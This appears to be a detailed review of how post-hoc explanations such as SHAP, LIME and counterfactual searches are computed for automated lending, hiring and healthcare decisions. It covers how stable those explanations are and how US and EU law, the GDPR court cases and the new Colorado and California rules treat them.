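# Explaining automated decisions in lending, employment and healthcare: whether post-hoc explanations support recourse, contestation and review

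## How explanations of automated decisions are produced and what they are used for

Lenders, employers and health institutions use statistical models to decide, or to help staff decide, who gets a loan, an interview or a treatment. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways too complicated for anyone to tell from the model itself why it produced a particular output. Institutions therefore use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward. One common kind is the feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. SHAP and LIME are the usual methods for computing it. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision, such as an extra $5,000 of income.

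Institutions in lending, healthcare and public services use such explanations to justify outcomes to the people affected, guide human reviewers and demonstrate compliance with regulation (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). Whether a single computed explanation can serve all three purposes depends a good deal on how it was produced.

### From application to refusal letter

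In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) built every step from loan application to letter, using a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict bad credit risk from details such as loan duration, checking account balance and credit history. They left out sex, age and foreign-worker status. The model estimates the probability of bad credit risk for each new applicant, and those above 25 per cent get no loan.

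The model scored one applicant at 70 per cent, which completed the decision but gave no reasons for it. To produce reasons, SHAP then assigns a number to every input, and the three inputs with the largest numbers are selected. Since an applicant can do little with a figure such as +0.135, a language model writes a letter using the three SHAP values, the applicant's data and the averages among accepted applicants. This applicant's letter gives the length of the loan as the main reason, 48 months against an average of around 18 among approved applicants, followed by a checking account balance of under 200 Deutschmarks. It lists credit history as a point in the applicant's favour. The language model makes the reasons readable, but it can also introduce discrepancies between the letter and the scoring model, and Van den Bulck and colleagues found plausible but false statements in some of the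 letters.

Banks' own procedures resemble this one up to the letter stage. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at Wells Fargo, describe how a lender like theirs might proceed. The lender fits a model to the records of past customers, some of whom defaulted, and picks a threshold for the predicted probability of default. To explain a refusal, analysts choose a reference profile, meaning an applicant or set of records to compare with the refused applicant, and divide the difference between the two scores among the inputs. The inputs with the largest shares become the stated reasons. Nair and colleagues add that real decisions are usually more complex, and that a person guided by the model may make the final decision.

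In the United States, those reasons go into an adverse action notice. The law requires lenders to send this notice when they deny credit and to state the principal reasons in it. The wording tends to be terse. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) cites "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as a typical entry and observes that notices in practice give no more than four reasons.

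These explanations leave out much of the decision. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. As Freiesleben, Meding and König explain in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), the lender relies instead on recorded data, which may be wrong, and an estimated probability, which may be inaccurate. It also needs a threshold, which reflects how much risk of error it will accept. A SHAP value or a counterfactual covers only the step from the recorded data to the model's output. It does not check whether the data are correct, and it does not justify the threshold.

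### Recourse, contestation, review and audit

Like the refused borrower, a job applicant rejected after a model screened their CV wants to know what stood in the way. So does a patient whose insurer refuses to cover a treatment after an automated assessment, and the patient often has less time to wait for a better result. A recruiter who sees a score beside an applicant's name, or a clinician who reads a patient's risk score, has to decide how far to rely on it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the clinician's case with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor weighs that list against medical knowledge before accepting or rejecting the prediction.

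Recourse is a change a person can make to get a favourable decision in future. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. The explanation has to name something within the person's power, so "three years younger" would not help. It should also give the size of the change, and it has to hold for the model in use when the person applies again. Huang and Grote call the setting cooperative because the applicant accepts the decision as sound and tries to meet its requirements.

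Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong or unlawful in order to have it reversed. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a borrower who contests a loan refusal maintains that they would have repaid, whereas one who seeks recourse accepts the prediction that they would not have. Evidence about the past decision, such as the data values on file or a demonstration that a forbidden characteristic changed the outcome, helps a person contest it. Huang and Grote hold that contesting a decision requires enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, and that overturning it outright requires stronger evidence. They also point out that the inputs useful for contesting a decision tend to be ones like race, gender or age, which are useless as advice because the person cannot readily change them. An accurate letter written to help with recourse can therefore leave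 a person without grounds to contest the decision.

Review is a human's check of an automated output, before or after it takes effect. A loan officer or clinician may have the file and the authority to override the score, but needs an explanation that shows when the score rests on bad grounds. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. An explanation with "patient ID" near the top would reveal a problem that accuracy figures would not. Review therefore depends on the explanation's faithfulness, the extent to which it reflects what the model did for that input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega warn in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that an unfaithful explanation could lead a clinician to rely on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

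An audit examines a system across many decisions, for example to look for discrimination. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) borrows a definition from software engineering, where an audit is an independent evaluation of whether a product conforms to the applicable rules and specifications. What auditors can do depends on their access. *Access Denied* (2025) distinguishes black-box access, which lets auditors submit inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, which lets them inspect the whole model, with grey-box access in between. Black-box access is enough for some direct tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the example of changing the race recorded for an individual and checking whether the recommendation changes.

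Explanations of single decisions are a weak tool for uncovering systematic bias. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), expected large-scale statistical analysis to do this better. They also noted that if the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it describes only some of the inputs on which the decision depended. An auditor who uses explanations needs them computed in the same way for everyone, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that white-box access yields more reliable ones.

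### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs nothing from the model except its outputs, and "local" because it approximates the model only near one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case by switching off parts of it at random, for instance by deleting words from a text. It obtains the model's output for each copy and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple linear model, limited to a few inputs, to the weighted outputs and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

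In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, π is the weight for closeness, L is the weighted sum of squared differences between f and g over the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set π to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original case and σ is a width that someone must choose. A larger width gives distant copies more weight in the fit, which can change the coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the case.

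### How SHAP works

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The players are the model's inputs, and the gain is the difference between the person's score and a baseline score.

Imagine revealing the person's inputs one at a time, in some order, and noting how far the expected score moves as each one appears. The movement can depend on which inputs came earlier. The Shapley value of an input is its average movement over all possible orders:

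φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The right-hand bracket is the change in expected score when input i is added to S, and the left-hand bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The values always add up to the full gap. If two adverse entries raise a risk score by 4 only when both are present, each receives a value of 2.

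Lundberg and Lee showed that only one attribution of this additive form meets three conditions at once. It matches the model's output, gives nothing to missing inputs, and never lowers an input's share when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This attribution is unique only once v is fixed, and the formula does not specify v. Because a model needs a value in every field, the software must fill in the unknown fields, usually from a reference profile or a larger set of records known as background data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that several different Shapley values exist for one prediction, depending on how each uses the model, the training data and the baseline.

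A toy hiring model in Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that an explanation can depend heavily on how the software fills in unknown fields. A moving company's model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores lifting ability. Among its applicants, 10 per cent are women who are not good lifters, 40 per cent are men who are not good lifters, and 50 per cent are men who are. The average score is 0.9, so a man who lifts well scores 0.1 above it. If the software fills unknown fields from the whole pool, sex receives the full 0.1 and lifting receives nothing. If it fills them only from applicants who match on the known fields, sex and lifting receive 0.05 each. Lifting receives credit because every good lifter in this pool is a man, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected score. Both results are exact Shapley values. An auditor who saw only the second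 would wrongly conclude that the model considers lifting ability as well as sex.

Exact computation takes much longer as inputs are added, because the number of possible sets doubles with each one. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore estimate the values from samples. One of them, Kernel SHAP, uses the same regression as LIME but with a different weighting, which Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

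### How a counterfactual search works

Wachter and colleagues begin from the output the person wanted and search for the closest input that would produce it. The search looks for altered data x′ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The person's actual data are x, the target output is y′, and d measures the distance between the actual and the altered data. The software gradually raises λ, which puts more weight on reaching the target, until the output is close enough. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. With this measure, usually only a few inputs change, which keeps the explanation short.

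The choice of distance measure can determine whether the result is realistic. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would raise each student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance and race fixed at its recorded value, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, well outside the range of real grades. With the distance they suggested, the search left the grade average at 2.7 and returned an exam score of 34.9.

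### A worked example

Suppose a lender uses the rule

score = 2 × income − debt ratio

with income in tens of thousands of dollars, the debt ratio in tens of per cent, and a pass mark of 4. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and a debt ratio of 40 per cent scores 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, and the lender refuses the loan.

For a linear rule the order in which inputs appear makes no difference, and the Shapley formula collapses. Nair and colleagues give the result: each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Lundberg and Lee have the same expression with the population average as the reference. Here is the applicant against two profiles that the lender would approve:

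| Reference profile | Reference score | Gap to applicant | Share of income | Share of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000, debt ratio 30% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $35,000, debt ratio 10% | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The main reason for refusal is income when the applicant is compared with the $40,000 profile, but debt, by a wide margin, when the applicant is compared with the $35,000 profile. Both rows use the same applicant and model, and neither contains an error. Merrick and Taly interpret such results to mean that an attribution always explains the difference between one person and another, so choosing the comparison person is part of deciding what to explain.

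The effect also occurs beyond toy rules. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and examined an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed. When the comparison group was passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27 per cent of their credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most.

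Nair and colleagues report that a common practice is to set the reference at or near the most favourable value of each input, and they consider percentiles such as the median more reasonable. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference for a refusal notice should sit near the approval line, since the notice has to explain why the application fell short. That seems right, and it would count somewhat against the $35,000 profile, which scores 2 points above the pass mark. But references near the line can still produce different explanations. A profile of $40,000 with a debt ratio of 40 per cent and a profile of $30,000 with a debt ratio of 20 per cent both score exactly 4, yet income accounts for the entire gap if the lender uses the first, and debt accounts for all of it if the lender uses the second.

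Those two borderline profiles are also the applicant's simplest counterfactuals: raising income to $40,000, or cutting the debt ratio to 20 per cent. Many combinations would also work, such as an income of $35,000 with a debt ratio of 30 per cent. Which one is nearest depends on how distance is measured. The closest passing point by plain squared distance in the rule's units is an income of $38,000 with a debt ratio of 36 per cent, a small change in both inputs. Under the distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest, the nearest point would usually change only one input, and that input would be the debt ratio if debt ratios vary much more than incomes in the lender's data.

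The same counterfactual can give one applicant advice and another evidence of an error. Someone who earns $30,000 can treat "With an income of $40,000 you would have been approved" as advice. Someone who already earns $40,000 can infer that the lender has the wrong figure on file and contest the refusal on that ground. Wachter and colleagues count this kind of guided data check among the important uses of counterfactuals. An adverse action notice that listed only "income" would give the applicant much less information.

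### Why the explanation can come out differently

Stability is the extent to which an explanation stays the same when someone reruns the method or retrains the model, or when the input changes slightly. An explanation may change for five main reasons.

Many explanation methods use random sampling, so two runs on the same model and the same person can give different results. LIME draws its altered copies at random, many SHAP implementations randomly draw background records or sets of inputs, and counterfactual searches begin from random starting points. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook, and Merrick and Taly make a similar complaint about the small samples behind Shapley-based methods. Drawing more samples generally reduces this variation but takes more computing time. Using one fixed reference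 profile for comparison and computing the result exactly avoids it.

The choice of method also affects which reason is given first. In the lending example, a local linear fit would return a slope of 2 for income and −1 for debt ratio for every applicant. A lender that ranked reasons by slope would therefore name income first in every refusal letter, even to people with good incomes and very heavy debts. For the applicant in the example, an attribution against the $35,000 profile puts debt first, while a counterfactual search can suggest changing either one.

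The reasons also depend on the choice of reference profile. More computation does not remove this dependence, because changing the reference changes the quantity being estimated, as Hwang and colleagues stress for background data in general. Two lenders with identical models but different reference profiles could send the same applicant different reasons, even if both computed them correctly.

A decision tree's output changes in steps, so a difference of a few dollars in an account balance can move an application across a cut-off and alter both the score and the ranking of reasons. As a result, two people with nearly identical files may receive different letters.

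Finally, lenders retrain their models. Suppose the applicant follows the advice and raises income to $40,000, but by then retraining has lowered the weight on income from 2 to 1.8. The new score is 1.8 × 4 − 4 = 3.2, and the lender refuses again, even though the original explanation was accurate when the lender sent it. Retraining is a serious problem for recourse, which depends on the model in use when the applicant reapplies. It is much less of a problem for contestation, which concerns the model behind the original decision, provided the lender has kept a copy.

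Retraining can change the explanation even when the data stay the same, since training often involves random steps. This reflects model multiplicity, in which several equally accurate models treat the same person differently or for different reasons. Hwang and colleagues distinguish it from disagreement between explanation methods and from variation between reruns of one method, because here the model itself differs. An applicant might pass under one model and fail under another, or fail under both, because of income in one and debt in the other. Even a faithful and perfectly stable explanation of the model in use would not show the applicant that an equally accurate alternative existed.

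## What the law expects an explanation to achieve

The law's requirements for an explanation determine whether it matters legally that the explanation could have come out differently. Some laws require a company to state its actual reasons. Others require information that the person affected can use, or give that person access to a human who can change the decision. Several of the main legal texts changed in 2025 and 2026, and some do not apply until 2027.

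### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, implements the act through Regulation B, and section 1002.9 of that regulation governs adverse action notices.

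A circular first released in September 2023 sets out the purposes of these notices (CFPB, 2024). The duty to give reasons is meant to help prevent and expose discrimination. The notice is also meant to explain to applicants why the lender refused them, so that they can improve their credit or have the lender's mistakes corrected. One short list of reasons therefore has to support recourse, contestation and the detection of discrimination.

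The detailed rules are mainly about accuracy. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of that section, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone because of a credit score may name only factors the scoring system used, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must do so even if the applicant would not see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives the age of a car as an example. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, such as a bar on applicants with a past bankruptcy, the lender must name that specific factor.

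The comments also cover decisions that combine a model and a loan officer. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes that stage but the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses after a further look, the reasons must come from both. A lender that ran SHAP on its scoring model in every case would sometimes explain the wrong stage of the decision.

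Applicants get much less help in using the reasons. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against them, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without indicating that the period was too short. The rules don't require a particular number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to be helpful. A notice can therefore satisfy these rules without giving the applicant any figure to aim at or check. Section 1002.9 also doesn't give the applicant a right to have a person review the decision.

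The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds separate duties that bind employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. Anyone who acts against a consumer on the basis of a consumer report and has used a credit score must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four, in order of their effect on the score. Creditors that relied on information from outside the application and their own files must also disclose that they did so. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists some less obvious sources that trigger a notice, including a corporate affiliate of the lender.

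An FCRA notice is more useful for contestation than a bare list of reasons because knowing the source gives the consumer a place to look for errors. But the key factors it lists explain the credit score, and the lender may have refused the loan for other reasons. The CFPB therefore does not accept them as a substitute for the reasons that ECOA requires. An applicant can receive two accurate lists with different entries at the top.

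### Complex models and the 2025 withdrawals

Neither act has an exception for models that are hard to explain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give the specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. Under the circular, neither complexity nor a lender's poor understanding of its own technology is an excuse.

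The 2023 circular covered how lenders word their reasons. Regulation B comes with sample forms that contain a checklist of common reasons, and the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest entry when the true reason was not on the list. If an algorithm refuses a loan because of the applicant's profession, giving the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed the profession mattered because it affects future income. A lender that cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" would be too vague. The CFPB added that specificity may matter more because the rules do not require lenders to explain how a factor relates to the decision.

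The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Their withdrawal removed no legal requirements, because the circulars were general statements of policy and imposed none. The duty to describe the factors accurately comes from the official comments, and the warning about ticking the nearest entry repeats Regulation B's appendix. But lenders no longer have the CFPB's express position that a model too complex to explain puts them in breach, or its examples of how specific a reason must be. This gives them somewhat more room to argue for vaguer wording.

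In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the changes, lists three main ones. The rule removes liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts the special credit programmes that for-profit lenders may offer to disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to vacate it.

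The amendment did not change the section on adverse action notices, but it reduced what applicants can do with a notice. Suppose many refused applicants learn from their notices that a neutral factor, such as length of residence, has excluded mainly members of one ethnic group. Under the amended regulation, that pattern supports a claim only if the lender designed or applied the factor as a proxy with discriminatory intent. Disparate impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, and under some state laws for other credit. One purpose of the duty to give accurate reasons has therefore lost much of its federal legal support.

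### The European Union: information for contesting a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) focuses on the person's ability to object. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

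These articles left it unclear who owed the information when one company computed a score and another used it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method in general terms but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

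The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the lender could not give one without knowing how the score was produced. The judgment places the duty to explain on the company that has the model. It also prevents a lender from escaping Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score indicates.

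The Court described the explanation itself in Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun and Bradstreet found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The customer asked for information about the logic of the assessment, and the dispute over how much the company had to reveal reached an administrative court in Vienna, which referred it to the Court.

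According to the Court, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step of the computation is enough, because most people could not use either. The Court based this standard on the purpose of the right, which is to let the person understand the decision well enough to express a view and contest it under Article 22.

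The Court also suggested that a company might give an adequate explanation by telling the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use that term. It left the national court to judge what was sufficient and did not indicate which of the many possible changes to the data the company should describe. It also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot impose a blanket exclusion on access to such information.

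Of the regimes considered so far, the GDPR as interpreted in these cases demands the most. The explanation must reflect what the company really did and be understandable to the person, and a human must be available to hear the objection. But its scope is narrower than that of the US credit rules, because a decision may fall outside Article 22 if a loan officer truly weighs the score against other evidence. The standard also serves only contestation, and does not oblige a lender to honour its explanation when the person comes back with a higher income.

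The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. Its Article 86 applies when a company or public body bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, even if the decision is not fully automated. These systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and the pricing of health insurance. A person whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. But the article does not provide for human review, and it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

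Under the act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A postponement would affect Article 86 indirectly, because the right to an explanation depends on the system being classified as high-risk.

### Employment

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, a more complete set of rights. They can obtain an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must provide a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it. If the platform suspends an account or refuses a payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send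 a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Colorado's new law gives applicants rights to correction and review, but includes much less about the reasons for a decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced a 2024 law that never took effect, and will apply from 1 January 2027. It covers jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. After an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out which kinds of data the system used and their sources. The person can correct false data,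 though not a score or a prediction, and can have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

None of this obliges the organisation to tell the applicant, who has to bring the challenge, why the system produced its output. As enacted, the statute does require the person reviewing the challenge to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence, have the authority to override the decision and not simply default to the system.

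The Colorado Department of Law tried to fill this gap in August 2026 with a first draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The draft added a duty to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately, and an organisation that could not explain them accurately would be in breach. Organisations would also have to disclose any risk score that formed part of the reasons, as well as any inference, such as a guess at the applicant's socioeconomic status, and the data behind it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, told employers that the draft went well beyond the statute.

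The draft still required little specificity. "Credit score and length of employment" would have been specific enough, as would "health condition information". Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises Kerry Thornhill's comment on a revised draft of October 2026, explains why a category of data is not enough. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the applicant learns that the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience, against a requirement of twelve, they can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew.

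In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft went too far in requiring organisations to release a person's final score or rank on request, because competitors or fraudsters might use the scores to reconstruct a model. The draft also presumes that a system influenced a decision if the human decision-maker saw its output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw considered this unfair to reviewers who reach the same conclusion independently, but the organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. The presumption seems a reasonable starting point, because an organisation is far better placed than an applicant to show what its reviewer did. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the final rules.

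California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's regulations apply only to systems that make a significant decision without human involvement, and they define involvement strictly. The human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiters meet this test has no obligations to applicants under these regulations.

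Where the rules apply, a person can find out how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must also let people opt out in advance or appeal afterwards to someone who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for some hiring and admissions tools that only assess ability, provided the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected job applicants may therefore have a right to information about the system but no right under these rules to appeal to a human.

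### Healthcare

US healthcare rules focus more on the medical judgment than on the model. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. Federal rules require them to decide whether care is medically necessary from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. The denial notice must give specific reasons and explain how to appeal. If the plan upholds the denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer.

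In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare explained how this applies to algorithms. For example, a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition. An attribution that accurately explained the prediction would not meet this requirement, because the patient is entitled to a medical reason. It could still be evidence that the plan had broken the rules if it showed that the denial rested on averages from other patients.

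Explanation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device. Under a 2016 statute, certain software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a device if, among other conditions, it enables health professionals to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. FDA guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and validation results, and point out missing or unusual patient data.

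This standard concerns usefulness to a reviewer and gives patients no right to an explanation. Failing it does not make software illegal, but the software may need to meet the requirements for medical devices. The guidance also concerns what a clinician has the opportunity to check. It takes experiments to find out whether clinicians do check, and whether an explanation helps them notice a bad recommendation.

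### What the texts leave open

None of these texts prescribes SHAP, LIME, a counterfactual search or any other technique. The US credit rules come closest to specifying a calculation. The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, using the average of either people who just passed or all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to either one.

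The two comparisons can give different main reasons. Suppose an applicant earns 30 points for payment history and 20 for credit use. If people who just passed average 35 and 40, the main reason is credit use, but if all applicants average 55 and 38, it is payment history. A lender may use either comparison and need not tell the applicant which it used. Nair and colleagues reported that a third comparison is common, in which applicants are compared with the most favourable value of each input. The comments expressly protect this practice only where it leads to substantially similar results.

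The law requires explanations to be accurate but does not settle how to measure accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the wording and the purposes of the US rules require faithful reasons, but they show that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs named in the explanation and checks whether the model's output stays about the same. Another removes those inputs and checks how far the output falls. Suppose income or savings alone would be enough to produce the same prediction. An explanation that names only income passes the first test but does badly on the second, because savings still support the prediction after income is removed. A regulator who wanted to enforce accuracy would have to decide which test matters for a refusal letter.

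Stability receives even less attention. No text requires a company to rerun its explanation method, report how much the results vary or keep its reasons constant after retraining. Colorado's statute requires organisations to keep records for three years. These records may include version numbers and change logs, which would help show which model produced a contested decision. They may not be enough to reproduce the explanation, which also depends on the reference profile and the random samples.

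The accuracy rule for US credit may indirectly limit instability in explanations. A lender may not omit a principal reason, so if two runs on the same application produce different lists of four reasons, at least one list is arguably incomplete. But the comments contain no test for deciding which one, and an applicant who receives one letter cannot know that the other list existed.

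## Mathematical results: what no explanation method can guarantee

Two runs of an explanation method on one application can produce different lists of reasons. More computation reduces the variation that comes from random sampling, but four theoretical papers published between 2022 and 2026 identify limits that would remain even if every lender computed its explanations exactly. Two concern stability: whether similar applicants can receive similar advice, and whether reasons can survive retraining. The other two concern how much a person can infer about a model from an explanation of one decision.

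### Similar applicants, different advice

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no method can point everyone who has recourse towards it and also give people with nearly identical files the similar advice they would normally expect.

They define recourse in terms of what a person can reach. Someone with data x can change them by at most a distance δ, since nobody can double their income in a few weeks. Some of the points within that distance may lead to a good enough outcome, such as an approval. An attribution φ is "recourse sensitive" if it points towards one of these points, y, for every person who has one:

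φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0

This standard is lenient because any good enough point will do, the size of the attribution doesn't matter, and the method may return anything for people who have no recourse. The other requirement is continuity, which means that φ has no jumps as x changes.

The running example is an automated check of profile pictures, which rejects a picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. Let x be the background's brightness minus the person's. Suppose the check accepts a picture when x² is at least 4, so x must be at most −2 or at least 2, and users can shift x by at most 3.

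A user at x = −1.5 can get to −2 by darkening the background but cannot get to 2 by lightening it, so the attribution for this user must be negative. By the same reasoning, it must be positive for a user at x = 1.5. If the attribution changes continuously between the two, it must be zero somewhere. Every user between them can fix the picture by reaching −2 or 2, and many can reach both, but a user whose attribution is zero gets no direction. The only way to avoid this is for the attribution to jump from "darker" to "lighter" between two users with almost identical pictures.

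The full proof embeds a one-dimensional case of this kind in a model with any number of inputs. Its assumptions are weak, mainly that the person cares only about the model's outputs, that some change of output would satisfy them, and that they have enough room to change their inputs. But the proof shows only that in every such setting some continuous model causes the problem, and many models do not.

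Common methods break one requirement or the other. SmoothGrad, which averages the slope of the score around a point, returns 2x for the score x². This is continuous, but it is zero at x = 0, so it suggests no change there even though moving either way would raise the score. Nearest counterfactuals always provide recourse when it exists, but they can change abruptly. In one example, a model refuses everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it, so two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice however close together they are. When Fokkema and colleagues ran SHAP, LIME and several slope-based methods on one rejected picture, all of them returned a flat map that treated person and background alike, so following it would have left the contrast between them unchanged.

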